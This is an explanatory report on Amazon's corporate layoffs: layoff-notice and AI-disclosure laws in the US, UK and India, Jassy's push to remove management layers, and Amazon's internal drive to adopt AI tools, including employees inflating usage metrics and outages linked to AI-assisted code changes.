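The paid period also helps Amazon meet its legal duties. The federal Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act requires employers with 100 or more full-time employees to give 60 days' written notice of a plant closure or mass layoff, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. Employees can spend those days at home as long as they remain on the payroll.

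Under the Act, a mass layoff occurs when at least 50 full-time employees at a single site lose their jobs within 30 days and they make up at least a third of the full-time staff there. The one-third condition does not apply if 500 or more lose their jobs. Shutting a site, or a distinct unit within it, counts as a plant closure if at least 50 full-time employees lose their jobs. Short summaries of the Act, such as the one from SHRM, an association of human resources professionals, often give a looser threshold of 50 layoffs at one worksite.

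An employer that gives too little notice can owe each employee up to 60 days of back pay and benefits. The US Department of Labor does not enforce the WARN Act, so employees or their representatives have to sue. Former employees of Tesla and Twitter have sued, according to Vanderbilt Law School, which describes Amazon's approach to the Act as careful by contrast.

If several groups of job cuts at one site are each too small to require notice, the Act also requires the employer to add together the jobs lost within any 90-day period. If the total reaches the threshold, every group is entitled to notice, unless the employer shows that the cuts had separate and distinct causes and were not an attempt to evade the Act. The 90 days are counted using the dates employment ends, not the dates employees are told.

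Suppose an office has 150 full-time employees, and 20 of them leave on 1 March, 20 on 1 April and 20 on 15 May. No group comes near 50. But all 60 leave within 76 days, and they make up 40% of the office, so the employer must give notice. Small changes to the example lead to different results:

| Version of the example | Most jobs lost in any 90 days | Share of the office | Must the employer give federal notice? |
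|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 60 | 40% | Yes |
| The third group leaves on 15 June | 40 | 27% | No |
| Each cut has its own cause, such as a cancelled product or a lost contract | 60 | 40% | No, if the employer can prove it |
| The office has 1,500 employees | 60 | 4% | No, unless the cuts shut down a distinct unit |

The last row is the most relevant to Amazon's headquarters, because an employer can cut hundreds of jobs at a very large office without meeting the federal test for a mass layoff.

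States can set stricter rules than federal law. Washington's law, often called a "mini-WARN" act, took effect in July 2025 and applies to employers with 50 or more employees in the state. It requires 60 days' notice when 50 or more people lose their jobs within 30 days, without the federal one-third condition. According to GeekWire, an employer must also disclose all terminations within 90 days of an earlier notice, which is why Amazon reported the 84 separate cuts.

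The state rule required Amazon to report job cuts that fell below the federal threshold. Amazon's filing covered all 121 jobs, although the largest group at one site was 49 people, in a Bellevue building, so on those figures no site reached even the federal minimum of 50. GeekWire's report contains no evidence that Amazon kept the Bellevue group below 50 on purpose, and doing so would not have kept the jobs out of the state filing.

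The 60-day deadline may also explain why the Washington notice for the Stores cuts became public only on 3 November. If employees learned on 7 October that they had 90 days, they would leave around 5 January, and Amazon would have until about 6 November to notify the state.

Some states, including New York, New Jersey and Maine, require 90 days' notice, according to Vanderbilt Law School. Amazon may therefore offer 90 days partly to use one standard across the country. In Washington and California, which require 60 days, employees get an extra month of pay.

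### Consultation in the United Kingdom

In Britain, an employer that proposes to make 20 or more people redundant at one establishment within 90 days must consult their union or elected representatives before it makes a final decision. The Trade Union and Labour Relations (Consolidation) Act 1992 requires consultation to begin at least 30 days before the first dismissal, or 45 days if the employer proposes 100 or more redundancies. The two sides must discuss ways to avoid dismissals, reduce their number and soften their effects. The employer does not have to reach an agreement, but it cannot treat the meetings as a formality.

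If an employer skips this step, an employment tribunal can order it to pay each affected employee a "protective award". The Employment Rights Act 2025 raised the maximum from 90 to 180 days' pay for dismissals from April 2026. For an employee on £60,000 a year, the maximum is now almost £30,000.

Nobody has published the number of British jobs in the October 2026 cuts, so it is unclear whether Amazon had to consult collectively. It did not have to if fewer than 20 people at each establishment faced redundancy. Even then, it would have had to follow a fair procedure with each person, give notice, and pay statutory redundancy to those with at least two years' service.

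### India's Industrial Relations Code

India's Industrial Relations Code, 2020 came into force in November 2025 and replaced three older labour laws. Its best-known rule requires factories, mines and plantations with 300 or more workers to get government permission before cutting jobs. The rule does not cover ordinary offices of any size.

Weaker protections can apply to office staff. A "worker" with at least a year of continuous service is entitled to a month's written notice with reasons, or a month's wages instead. The employer must also notify the government, pay compensation of 15 days' average pay for each completed year of service, and put another 15 days' wages per person into a retraining fund.

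Whether an Amazon employee benefits depends on the definition of a worker. The Code includes people who do skilled, technical, operational or clerical work. It excludes those in mainly managerial or administrative roles, and supervisors who earn more than 18,000 rupees a month, as practically any supervisor in an Amazon office does. Indian courts look at a person's main duties rather than their job title. A software engineer who writes code and manages nobody has a good argument for being a worker, but an engineering manager probably does not. Product and program managers are harder to classify because many of them manage nobody.

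### Whether an employer must name AI as a reason

A federal WARN notice must include job titles, numbers and dates, but usually does not have to explain why the employer is cutting jobs. Washington's form has a question about whether the employer is moving the work or contracting it out, but none about AI. British employers must give their reasons to employee representatives, and the form they use to notify the government lists new technology as a possible reason. The public does not normally see either document.

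New York was the first American state to ask employers about automation in layoff notices. Its WARN rules apply to employers with 50 or more full-time employees. They cover layoffs of at least 25 people if those make up at least a third of a site's staff, and any layoff of 250 or more (Gutstein and Uddin, 2025). Since March 2025, the notice form has included a checkbox for "technological innovation or automation". An employer that ticks it must name the technology, according to the National Law Review.

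Government Technology's *How many companies in N.Y. have reported replacing employees with AI?* reported that 162 employers filed more than 750 notices in almost a year, affecting nearly 28,300 employees, and that none gave AI as a reason. Those employers included Amazon, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, according to HR Grapevine's *NYC labor data reveals zero cases of AI-driven layoffs* (2026).

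Amazon's answer does not necessarily contradict Galetti's October 2025 memo, which cited AI only as a reason to run a leaner company. Gutstein and Uddin describe the form's question as whether job losses are "related to" innovation or automation. Galetti's reason might qualify if the question is read broadly, but not if it covers only machines doing the work of the people who left.

Two more states passed disclosure laws in 2026. Connecticut's, which took effect on 1 October, requires employers that must give federal WARN notice to tell the state whether the layoffs are related to their "use of artificial intelligence or another technological change", as quoted by the law firm Paul Hastings.

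California requires more detail, but from fewer employers. Governor Gavin Newsom signed its law, SB 951, on 30 September. It applies only when AI or other automation causes a layoff "in whole or in substantial part", according to the text on GovBuddy's *SB 951* (2026). The employer must then list the jobs affected, the functions it will automate and the type of AI system involved. An employer that does not consider AI a substantial cause can omit these details, so a notice that does not mention AI does not prove that AI played no part. The start date is uncertain. *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026) gives July 2027, but the text on GovBuddy contains no such date, and most California laws take effect on 1 January of the following year.

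New York's legislature also passed a broader bill, the AI Labor Information Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul had not signed by late August 2026. It would require listed companies and businesses with more than 50 employees to report each year on the jobs and working hours they cut or added because of AI. Layoff notices don't record vacancies that employers leave open because of AI. The bill would require companies to count these too, according to the New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026).

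No national law yet requires companies to report AI-related layoffs. Senators Mark Warner, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act in 2025. Their bill would make companies and federal agencies report these layoffs to the Department of Labor, which would publish the results. Three House members introduced a version in June 2026, but Congress had passed neither bill by early December.

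Supporters argue that governments need data on job losses to plan for them. Michelle Hinchey, who sponsored the New York bill in the state senate, wants regular data on which industries and regions are losing or gaining work, so that the state knows where to pay for training. Sara Jacobs, a House sponsor of the federal bill, made a similar case, saying that nobody yet knows when or how far AI will change employment.

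The main objection is that employers' answers may be worthless. An employer may not want to tell a state that it is replacing people with software, and officials have no easy way to check a "no". Honest employers may also struggle to answer when AI is one of several reasons. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer whom Giella interviewed, argued that "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox" without clear guidance on what counts.

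A survey gives some reason to doubt New York's count of zero. In August 2026, 4% of service firms told the New York Fed, the regional branch of the US central bank, that they had laid off workers because of AI. At that rate, about six of the 162 employers in New York's filings would have ticked the box. The comparison is rough because the survey came several months after the filings and included firms whose layoffs were too small to require notice. Still, some employers probably had AI-related layoffs and did not report them.

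California's approach may produce better evidence, because former employees can dispute a notice that names a particular task and the system that took it over. But it does little about employers that don't mention AI. The penalty for failing to give a required notice is at most $500 a day, and the state would first have to show that AI was a substantial cause of the layoffs.

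## Removing layers of management

Amazon said it made both of its large rounds of cuts partly because it had too many layers of management. Andy Jassy had made that argument in a memo to staff in September 2024, more than a year before the first round. Management writers use the term "delayering" for removing levels between the chief executive and the people who do the work.

### The memo of September 2024

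Jassy wrote that Amazon had added a lot of managers and layers of management as its teams grew. Staff now held "pre-meetings for the pre-meetings for the decision meetings". More managers felt they had to review each proposal before it could go ahead, and people running projects made fewer recommendations because they expected someone else to decide.

He considered this a bad way to make most of Amazon's decisions, which he called "two-way doors" because the company can reverse them. If a team rewords a product page and sales fall, it can restore the old wording the next day. Waiting for four managers to approve the change may cost the company more than a bad change would.

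Jassy asked every organisation led by a member of the "s-team", his group of senior executives, to raise its ratio of non-managers to managers by at least 15% by the end of March 2025. He also opened a "Bureaucracy Mailbox" for complaints about needless rules and processes, and promised to read the emails himself.

The memo's best-known measure was the return to the office five days a week from 2 January 2025. Until then, office staff had to come in at least three days a week. Jassy still allowed remote work for a sick child, an emergency at home, a trip to see customers or a day or two of quiet coding. Anyone who wanted a standing exception needed approval through their s-team leader. Jassy argued that people learn the company's culture, invent things and teach each other more easily in person. He wrote that 15 months of the three-day rule had strengthened that belief, but he gave no data.

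The office rule fits poorly with the rest of the memo. Managers previously had the final say on remote work, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Andy Jassy’s crusade against Amazon’s bureaucracy led to 1,500 tip line complaints*. Jassy moved that decision to the top of the company while asking for other decisions to be made closer to the front line.

### What a 15% higher ratio means

Suppose an organisation has 1,150 individual contributors and 115 managers, a ratio of 10 to 1. A 15% increase takes the ratio to 11.5. If the number of individual contributors stays the same, the organisation can have only 100 managers, which is 13% fewer (1 − 1/1.15). But it can reach the same ratio in other ways:

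| Method | Individual contributors | Managers | People who leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1,150 | 115 | |
| Remove managers | 1,150 | 100 | 15 |
| Turn managers into individual contributors | 1,164 | 101 | 0 |
| Hire individual contributors | 1,323 | 115 | 0 |
| Cut both groups | 1,035 | 90 | 140 |

In the last row, most of the people who leave are not managers. The ratio still rises, because managers make up 18% of the cuts but only 9% of the original staff.

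The number of layers depends on the span of control, the number of people who report directly to one manager. Take an organisation with 4,096 staff at the bottom. If each manager has four direct reports, the staff need 1,024 managers, who need 256 managers of their own, and so on up to one person at the top. With a span of eight, the pyramid is much flatter:

| | Span of four | Span of eight |
|---|---|---|
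| Layers of managers | 6 | 4 |
| Managers | 1,365 | 585 |
| Individual contributors per manager | 3 | 7 |
| Managers as a share of all staff | 25% | 12.5% |

Doubling the span from four direct reports to eight removes 57% of the managers and two of the six people who might want to review a proposal on its way up. It also doubles the time each manager needs for direct reports. Weekly half-hour meetings with each of them take four hours instead of two.

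Jassy's target was far more modest. A 15% higher ratio would remove 178 of the 1,365 managers in the taller pyramid, but the average span would rise only to about 4.5, and the organisation would still need six layers. Reducing that to five would require raising the ratio by about 43%. Real organisations are less regular, and removing a manager who has only one or two direct reports can remove a layer in that part of the company. Even so, an organisation could meet the target without reducing the number of layers from top to bottom.

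### How Amazon reached the target

In October 2024, analysts at the bank Morgan Stanley estimated that Amazon could let go of up to 13,834 of its 105,770 managers, or 13%, according to Shibu (2025) in *Amazon CEO Andy Jassy Says the 'Way to Get Ahead' at Amazon*. The estimate is based on removing managers and keeping everyone else. If all 105,770 managers were corporate employees, they would make up three in ten of Amazon's roughly 350,000 corporate staff, so the figure probably includes managers in warehouses and delivery.

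NBC Boston (2024) rounded the estimate to 14,000 and cited organisational experts who saw Amazon as an early sign of flatter companies elsewhere. But the mass layoff of managers did not happen that winter. Amazon said in March 2025 that it had reached the goal, and that there were several ways to do so "without eliminating roles". Shibu reported that it had combined teams and moved some managers down a level.

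Combining two teams of five under one manager frees the other manager to take another post or become an individual contributor. Moving a manager down a level improves the ratio only if that person stops managing people. Amazon does not seem to have published its ratio before or after the change, or the number of managers who changed jobs, so outsiders cannot verify the result.

Jassy told staff at a meeting that month that he wanted to reduce the number of middle managers further. "There's no award for having a big team," he said, in a recording obtained by Business Insider. He wanted ambitious managers to stop expanding their teams to get promoted, and pointed out that some of AWS's most successful products had started with about a dozen people.

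In his annual letter to shareholders in April 2025, Jassy reported that the mailbox had received almost 1,000 responses and led to more than 375 changes, according to Fortune (2025). By September the totals were more than 1,500 reports and about 455 changed processes. The roughly 500 later reports had therefore led to only about 80 more changes, perhaps because Amazon had already made the easy ones or was still working through the rest. Fortune asked in April what the changes were and had received no answer when it published. A change could be anything from abolishing a chain of approvals to shortening an expenses form, so the totals are weak evidence that Amazon now makes decisions faster.

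The office rule had a clumsier start. Some staff found too few desks and parking spaces when they came back in January 2025.

### Jassy's "culture" explanation

Seven months after Amazon announced that it had met the target, it cut about 14,000 corporate jobs and again cited layers of management. Jassy answered a question about headcount on a call with investors on 30 October 2025, two days after Amazon announced the cuts. He said the reason was culture, and that the decision was "not really financially driven" and "not even really AI-driven, not right now, at least".

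CRN's *Amazon CEO Explains Layoffs, Buying ‘A Lot Of Nvidia,’ AI Chip Innovation* (2025) has the fullest text of his answer. Jassy said that a company that grows as fast as Amazon did ends up with many more people and layers. He said this can slow the company down by weakening, without anyone noticing, the "ownership" of the people who do the work and should be making most of the reversible decisions. By "culture" he meant much the same problem as in the 2024 memo.

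The headline of Axios' *Amazon CEO says layoffs aren't about AI* (2025) omits Jassy's qualification, "not right now, at least", which the article quotes. The qualification matters because Jassy had predicted in a June 2025 memo that AI would shrink Amazon's corporate workforce. He was also speaking only about that week's 14,000 cuts, so his remark cannot explain the later rounds.

"Not really financially driven" describes Amazon's motive for the cuts. Amazon stops paying a manager's salary whether it cut the job to save money or to speed up decisions, so an outsider could not tell the motive from the accounts.

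### Whether the people cut were managers

Fortune (2025) wrongly reported that Amazon had "laid off 14,000 middle managers". GeekWire found that software engineers held more than a quarter of the jobs cut in Washington state in that round, and Axios' *Seattle braces as Amazon cuts 2,300 jobs locally* (2025) also noted heavy cuts in recruiting. The 14,000 figure matches Morgan Stanley's estimate from a year earlier only by coincidence.

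The January 2026 round fits the explanation somewhat better. GeekWire found a significant number of "Manager III" and "Senior Manager" titles in software and product teams among the 2,198 jobs on the Washington list, and concluded that Amazon was cutting layers of oversight as well as individual contributors. Engineering management was hit hard, but software developers were again the largest group.

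CRN's *Amazon Layoffs Hit Software Developers, Engineers, Directors And Managers In Washington* went through the same list. It included directors of finance, software development and research science, whose departure could well shorten a chain of command. It also included hundreds of software engineers, some of them in the most junior grade, where cuts don't remove a layer of management. The list also had dozens of administrative, executive and human resources assistants. Some of their jobs could have been cut as a result of removing layers of management, since an executive with fewer directors may need fewer assistants.

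Job titles are again a poor guide to how many of these people managed others. The managing roles CRN lists include customer success managers and risk managers, many of whom manage a client or a risk rather than people. The same problem affects the 57 job cuts in Washington in May and June 2026, where GeekWire found risk managers among nine laid-off remote employees.

Amazon's internal job levels don't show who is a manager either. A software engineer can be at level 5 or 6, and a principal engineer is at level 7, according to Ahmad's *Amazon SDE Levels Explained*. ShiftMag's *Inside the AWS Hierarchy* gives the same levels for senior and principal engineers at AWS. Many managers are also at these levels, so a count of the people cut at levels 5 to 7 would include both managers and engineers who manage nobody.

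Middle managers made up an average of 22% of annual layoffs at American employers from 2018 to 2022, and about 29% later, according to Korn Ferry's *The Great Flattening Experiment*. Nobody seems to have published a comparable figure for Amazon. Its cuts would have raised the ratio of non-managers to managers only if managers' share of the layoffs was higher than their share of the corporate workforce, which Amazon has not published either.

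Amazon probably did remove some layers of management, especially in January 2026, but that explains only some of the cuts. The lists include many engineers, and most of the jobs whose titles are public look like those of individual contributors. Amazon would need another reason to cut those jobs. It might have dropped the employees' projects, merged their teams or decided that fewer people could do the same work.

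The way Amazon organised the cuts may partly explain this mixture. Managers could make their cuts in October or wait until the new year, according to people who spoke to Bloomberg for *Amazon Gears Up to Ax Thousands More Corporate Employees* (2026). Leaders who were already reorganising their teams could cut other jobs at the same time.

For the smaller rounds of 2026, Amazon mostly stopped using the word "layers" and referred to reviews or structure. A new structure can have fewer layers, or the same number of layers and fewer teams.

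### Research on flatter companies

*Corporate Hierarchy* (Ewens and Giroud, 2025) describes three main explanations economists give for why companies have layers of management. One is that managers are specialists who solve the unusual problems that the people below them cannot. Another is that no executive can absorb all the information a large company produces. The third is that layers let managers monitor staff and motivate them with the prospect of promotion. But passing information up and down through layers takes time and distorts it. The best number of layers depends on how the benefits compare with these drawbacks, and it differs from company to company.

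Ewens and Giroud used 18.1 million online résumés to estimate how many layers 3,454 listed American companies had. If people at a company often move from job A to job B but rarely back, B probably ranks higher, and if they move both ways about equally often, the two jobs are probably in the same layer. The average company had six layers. The average was ten in an earlier version of the paper, which used a smaller sample, so the count is uncertain. But several of the main comparisons between tall and flat companies appear in both versions.

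In those comparisons, companies with more layers had higher operating performance, steadier share prices and more patents, though not better ones. The earlier version also reported that they had higher overheads and lower revenue per employee, which is closer to Jassy's complaint. These are all correlations, and profitable companies may simply be able to afford more managers.

The same research gives Jassy some support on speed. Flatter companies coped better with Covid-19, which Ewens and Giroud read as a sign of agility. Companies facing stronger competitive threats also had flatter hierarchies. This evidence is indirect because résumés do not show how long decisions took. Drug companies, however, added layers when the pandemic raised demand for their products.

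Caliendo, Monte and Rossi-Hansberg found in *The Anatomy of French Production Hierarchies* that French manufacturers, too, added layers of management when they expanded substantially. Jassy is therefore right that growth brings layers, but some of Amazon's may have been a normal part of running a larger company rather than an accident.

His ambition to run "the world's largest startup" also rests on a slightly romantic view of start-ups. *The myth of the flat start-up* (Lee, 2022) found that flatter hierarchies can help young companies produce novel ideas but hurt their commercial success. Lee told Knowledge at Wharton that without managers, employees may compete for projects, explore endlessly and leave. The most successful companies that start flat usually add levels of management at about 20 or 30 employees. These findings come from companies far smaller than Amazon, so they are weak evidence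 on whether a company with six layers should have five.

Removing managers works better if they have less to do. *Collaborative Work Management Technologies and Managerial Intensity in U.S. Corporations* studied companies that adopted software for planning and tracking shared work. Their managerial intensity, which measures the number of managers relative to staff, fell by 3.2%. Their job advertisements also put 5% to 7% more emphasis on working in decentralised settings. The paper attributes the drop to each manager having less supervision to do, not to managers becoming able to supervise more. The drop is much smaller than the 13% that Jassy's target implies if the number of individual contributors stays the same, and Amazon gave its organisations only about six months.

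Managers with more direct reports have less time for each one if the workload does not shrink. *Can flatter orgs undermine people management?* (2026), a post on a workforce data blog, examined staff ratings of managers with 1 to 22 direct reports. The ratings covered how well managers coached, set goals, explained expectations and gave feedback. The post argued that having more direct reports can leave managers less capacity for this work. It calls its estimates causal, which holds only if the model captured every other relevant difference between managers of small and large teams.

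### Critics' objections and Amazon's replies

Critics of delayering worry most about that lost coaching. Fortune (2026) argued that wider spans could work if AI takes over managers' administrative chores, but that managers with too many direct reports may be exhausted and have no time to mentor. Turner (2026), who runs a talent consulting firm, argued that cutting middle managers destroys the training ground for future leaders, and that companies will not notice until about 2028. He has a commercial interest in the subject and his date is a guess, but wider spans do leave fewer junior management posts. In the pyramid with 4,096 staff at the bottom, doubling the span cuts the number of first-level management posts from 1,024 to 512.

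Turner was writing about companies in general, and Amazon has not answered him. Jassy's remarks about big teams suggest a partial reply, that people should not need to manage others to advance. Amazon's engineers can already become principal engineers without managing anyone. This only partly addresses Turner's point, because a principal engineer may still have had no practice running a department.

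O'Reilly, a technology publisher, raised a different objection, arguing that AI is making managers more important just as companies remove them. It cited a 2026 Microsoft report in which culture, manager support and similar factors accounted for twice as much of AI's reported impact as individual effort did. The figure is based on what workers reported, and it measures the support managers give, not the number of managers a company needs. By contrast, some executives expect employees who direct AI systems to need less supervision, and Beth Galetti told Amazon staff in October 2025 that AI was a reason to run a leaner company.

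Employees objected more to the office rule than to the ratio. Those who spoke to Fortune (2024) on the day of the memo thought the rule went against Amazon's stated aim of being the best employer. In the memo, Jassy acknowledged that some people would have to rearrange their lives and gave them until January to do it. Others suspected that Amazon wanted people to resign so that it would not have to lay them off. Reuters reported that Jassy denied this at a staff meeting in November 2024 and said the rule was meant to strengthen the culture. Amazon has not published figures that would show whether resignations rose after the rule.

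## The push to use AI inside Amazon

In June 2025, nine months after his memo on bureaucracy, Andy Jassy predicted in a memo to staff that within a few years AI would "reduce our total corporate workforce as we get efficiency gains" from using it across the company. He wrote that Amazon would need fewer people for some current jobs and more for other kinds of work, but that it was hard to know how the two would balance out.

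Jassy based the forecast on AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for a user, such as writing code or researching a question. Amazon had already built or was building more than 1,000 generative AI services and applications. Jassy told staff to take training, use AI whenever they could and work out how to "get more done with scrappier teams".

His prediction combines three claims: staff use AI, AI raises their output, and Amazon can then remove jobs. An engineer can use AI every day and produce no more than before, and a team that produces more can build extra features instead of shrinking. Press reports often treat evidence for one claim as evidence for all three.

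### How Jassy has restated the forecast

Fortune (2025) reported that Jassy repeated the prediction about two weeks later and said agents were already handling coding, analytics and research at Amazon. That October he told investors that the first 14,000 job cuts were not really driven by AI, at least not yet.

He sounded more certain in an October 2026 interview on a podcast from the venture capital firm a16z. Huxiu's *亚马逊CEO 深度访谈* (2026), a Chinese account of the interview, quotes him as saying that the number of people in traditional jobs at large companies is bound to keep falling. This prediction is about certain jobs at large companies in general, whereas the memo was about Amazon's whole corporate workforce. The quotation is a translation, so small differences in wording may mean little. The same month, he said that young people could not wish AI away but that human judgement remained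 essential (Fore, 2026, *Amazon CEO Andy Jassy says young people can’t run away from AI*).

Jassy does not seem to have said how many jobs AI will remove, so his forecast is hard to test. The job cuts since the memo do not confirm it, because Amazon could have made them for reasons unrelated to AI.

### The tools

Amazon's main coding tool is Kiro, which it launched in July 2025 and also sells to other companies. An engineer describes a feature in plain language, and Kiro helps plan, write and test it. In November 2025, Amazon told staff in a memo that it did "not plan to support additional third-party AI development tools", according to Telecom Live's *Amazon wants 80% of its developers to use AI for coding*. That wording does not exclude outside tools Amazon already supported, but Telecom Live described the company as actively discouraging everything except Kiro.

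Engineers in Stores have other tools. AI Teammate reads chats, documents and tickets in order to automate tasks, and Pippin turns ideas into technical designs, People Matters reported.

Staff who don't write software mostly use Quick and Aza. Quick answers questions about data, does research and builds automated workflows. Aza answers questions about pay, benefits and IT, and can book a meeting room or apply for leave. Beth Galetti, the head of human resources, described both in an August 2026 article, *I'm an Amazon SVP who hadn't coded in 25 years*. She also wrote that more than 1,500 people in her organisation had joined a competition to build their own tools with AI.

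### Targets and tracking

Amazon wants more than 80% of its developers to use AI every week. This is easy for each developer to do, since asking Kiro a single question might count.

Stores has a more demanding target. It wants 80% of its more than 2,100 engineering teams to adopt "AI-native" practices, meaning they build AI into how they work, according to an internal document that Business Insider obtained. Shopifreaks' *Amazon is tracking AI adoption among 2,100+ retail engineering teams* (2026) reported that about 60% had done so by February 2026. Stores also expected at least 25 teams to increase their output tenfold during the year, and was pushing others to triple theirs.

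Stores tracks progress by counting the tools' monthly users and each engineer's weekly deployments (releases of new or changed software). It also asks engineers whether they would recommend the tools, and records how often they produce something with AI or give feedback on it.

Managers can also look at individual employees' AI use. An internal system called Clarity records how often employees use AI tools and whether they come to the office, two people with knowledge of the system told The Information.

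### Whether AI use counts in reviews and promotion

Reports and company statements conflict on whether employees' use of AI affects their evaluations. In February 2026, Asia Business Daily's *Amazon Encourages Use of In-house AI Tool 'Kiro'* relayed The Information's report that Amazon considers AI use in evaluations, including for promotion. Amazon later said it has no central mandate to use AI tools. It said it tracks token use to understand cost and efficiency, and does not encourage token use as a measure of a developer's performance, according to PYMNTS's *Amazon Workers Say Pressure Leads to Needless AI Use*. An employee quoted in the same article said managers were looking at the numbers anyway.

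In October 2026, Amazon's senior engineers discussed measures of AI use, such as token use and tool adoption, in a memo to all software engineers and their managers. Terkowitz (2026) published the memo with an introduction in *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*. The memo calls the measures "deeply flawed" but says they correlate well with the results that matter, so engineers could use them, with care and judgement, when thinking about their careers and their organisation's performance. According to *Amazon admits AI metrics are flawed but says they still count* (Tilo, 2026), the memo does not say whether the measures count in formal reviews or promotion decisions.

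These accounts are compatible if Amazon has no company-wide rule but lets managers consider AI use. Employees hoping for promotion would still have good reason to keep their AI usage numbers high.

The memo gives engineers some protection if they find that AI does not help their work. It tells them to document why and raise it with their manager, and says this should count as a finding, not a failing. *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing* (Osmonbekov, 2026) likewise reports that Amazon wants staff to embrace AI but recognise when it doesn't help.

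### How a usage target can reward useless work

Tokens are the small pieces of text, often parts of words, that an AI model reads and writes. Suppose one engineer uses 50,000 tokens to fix a fault in the checkout, and another uses 5 million by having an agent summarise the same unread documents every hour. The second engineer would look a hundred times as active on a chart of token use, despite having produced nothing useful.

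In spring 2026, Amazon began widely deploying MeshClaw, a tool that lets employees create agents and connect them to workplace software. Some staff said colleagues were using it for unnecessary tasks to raise their token counts, according to Ars Technica's *Amazon employees are "tokenmaxxing" due to pressure to use AI tools* (2026). Employees call this practice "tokenmaxxing". An analyst quoted in Roytburg's *'That doesn't sound very healthy'* (2026) warned that it could turn AI use into a game.

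A leaderboard called Kirorank, which scored employees on their activity in Kiro, made the problem worse. Some employees gave agents needless work to climb the ranking, using computing capacity that Amazon had to pay for. Amazon shut the leaderboard down and said it had never been a formal or approved tool. Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president in charge of technology for Amazon's shops, told staff, "Please don't use AI just for the sake of using AI". HR Brew's *Amazon cautions employees against ‘tokenmaxxing,’ as companies grapple with growing AI costs* connected the warning to the large AI bills that many companies now face.

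Amazon has since adopted a measure called normalised deployments, which tracks engineers who regularly use AI to write useful code. It is harder to inflate than a token count because an engineer has to release something. But engineers might still inflate it by splitting one change into several, depending on how Amazon normalises the count.

The correlation claimed in the October memo is also weaker evidence than it sounds. If all engineers use Kiro, those who write more code will use more tokens, whether or not Kiro makes them faster. Good teams may also be quicker to adopt new tools. The memo adds that people who are not adopting AI "or increasing output metrics" are falling behind, which is partly true by definition.

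It tells managers to find out why teams in the lowest tenth for AI use are not using it effectively, and to check that teams in the highest tenth are delivering more. The second check is more useful because it could reveal tokenmaxxing. Some teams will always be in the lowest tenth, however widely Amazon uses AI.

### Amazon's productivity figures

Amazon's best-known claims compare the time a task took with AI to the time it would have taken without:

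| Task | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuild the core of Bedrock, an AWS service that runs AI models | 6 engineers for 76 days | 40 people for a year |
| Upgrade an average program to a newer version of the Java language | A few hours | 50 days of a developer's work |
| Carry out one check in human resources | 1 second | Nearly 4 hours |

Jassy gave the Bedrock figures in the a16z interview. Six people for 76 days is about one thirty-second of the labour of 40 people for a year. But the 40-person figure is an estimate, since no such team rebuilt the same software without AI. Engineers often misjudge how long a project will take, and Amazon may have assigned unusually good people to this one.

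The Java figures come from a post by Jassy in August 2024. He estimated that Amazon had saved 4,500 years of developers' work, and wrote that developers had accepted 79% of the AI's proposed changes without further edits. At 250 working days a year, that equals about 22,500 upgrades of 50 days each. Without the AI, Amazon would probably have left many of the programs on the old version for longer rather than assign thousands of developers to upgrade them all by hand, so the saving was probably not in wages.

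The human resources example is from Galetti's competition. She wrote that the automated check saves tens of thousands of hours a year. To save 20,000 hours, staff would have to run it about 5,000 times a year, which is plausible in a company with 1.6 million employees.

Other examples are about speed. Bishop's *Amazon rewrites its software engineering playbook* (2026) reports that an AWS team called Velocity Labs took an open-source AI model from concept to public release in less than a week. *A return to two-pizza culture* (All Things Distributed, 2026) reports that an employee named Thomas used Kiro to build the first prototype of Quick's desktop version in one night. Three engineers joined within a week, after a vice president saw the prototype and backed the project.

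AI only partly explains that speed. Repeated rounds of approval had stopped the team's ideas from reaching customers, and Thomas did not wait for permission. Some AWS teams now build a working demo before they write the six-page paper that Amazon traditionally requires for a new product, GeekWire reported. Kiro makes the demo faster to build, but not having to write the paper first also saves time, so it is hard to separate the effect of AI from that of the reduced bureaucracy Jassy wants.

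These examples are good evidence that AI can greatly speed up some projects at Amazon, but companies publicise their successes, so the examples are a poor guide to AI's effect on the average engineer. The internal figures from Stores would be more informative, but those made public are mostly adoption rates and targets.

### Employees' complaints

In Varsha Bansal's March 2026 Guardian article, *Amazon is determined to use AI for everything*, more than half a dozen current and former corporate employees said that AI tools were rolled out haphazardly and made them less productive. One, a software developer in New York, said she now spent most of her time fixing what AI broke. She said Kiro often produced flawed code, which she had to correct or throw away. Some of the employees also feared that they were training their own replacements.

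AI also made it so easy to build new tools that engineering teams in the retail business were creating overlapping ones faster than anyone retired them, according to an internal document described in Shopifreaks' *An internal Amazon document warns that AI is accelerating tool duplication* (2026). Each duplicate counts as output when it is built, but someone then has to maintain or remove it.

The most organised protest was an open letter to Jassy and his senior executives in November 2025 from Amazon Employees for Climate Justice, a staff group that campaigns on the company's environmental record. The signatories accuse Amazon of making employees use AI while preparing for a future in which they are "easier to discard". They describe higher expected output, shorter deadlines and orders to build AI tools for wasteful purposes. They want working groups of non-managers to have a say in whether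 and how Amazon makes AI-related layoffs or freezes hiring. The letter also covers climate goals and surveillance.

The letter eventually had 1,235 employee signatures, or about 0.08% of Amazon's workforce. Fortune (2025) also called the signatories a fraction of the total. They included warehouse workers and drivers as well as office staff, and a few gave job titles in seller support or customer service, two of the areas cut in October 2026. Signatures don't measure how common a complaint is, since people who disagree don't sign and others may be afraid to. Fortune (2026) reported that in June 2026 the group's members were still calling for limits on Amazon's expansion of AI infrastructure.

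Higher expected output does not contradict Amazon's productivity claims. If a manager halves a deadline on the assumption that AI has made the task twice as fast, the engineer may deliver more and still be worse off. The complaint that AI makes people slower does challenge those claims, but it comes from a small number of interviews.

### Outages and AI-assisted changes

In March 2026, four serious failures hit Amazon's shopping site in one week. In the worst, shoppers could not check out, see prices or reach their accounts for about six hours. Amazon blamed a faulty software deployment.

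Treadwell used the weekly meeting on retail technology to examine what had gone wrong. A document prepared for the meeting listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as one factor in a pattern of incidents going back to the third quarter of 2025. Someone deleted the reference before the meeting, according to a Financial Times report summarised by Fortune (2026). Treadwell also acknowledged in a briefing note that best practices and safeguards for AI coding tools were not yet fully established, according to eWeek's *Amazon’s AI-Written Code Keeps Breaking Its Own Website*.

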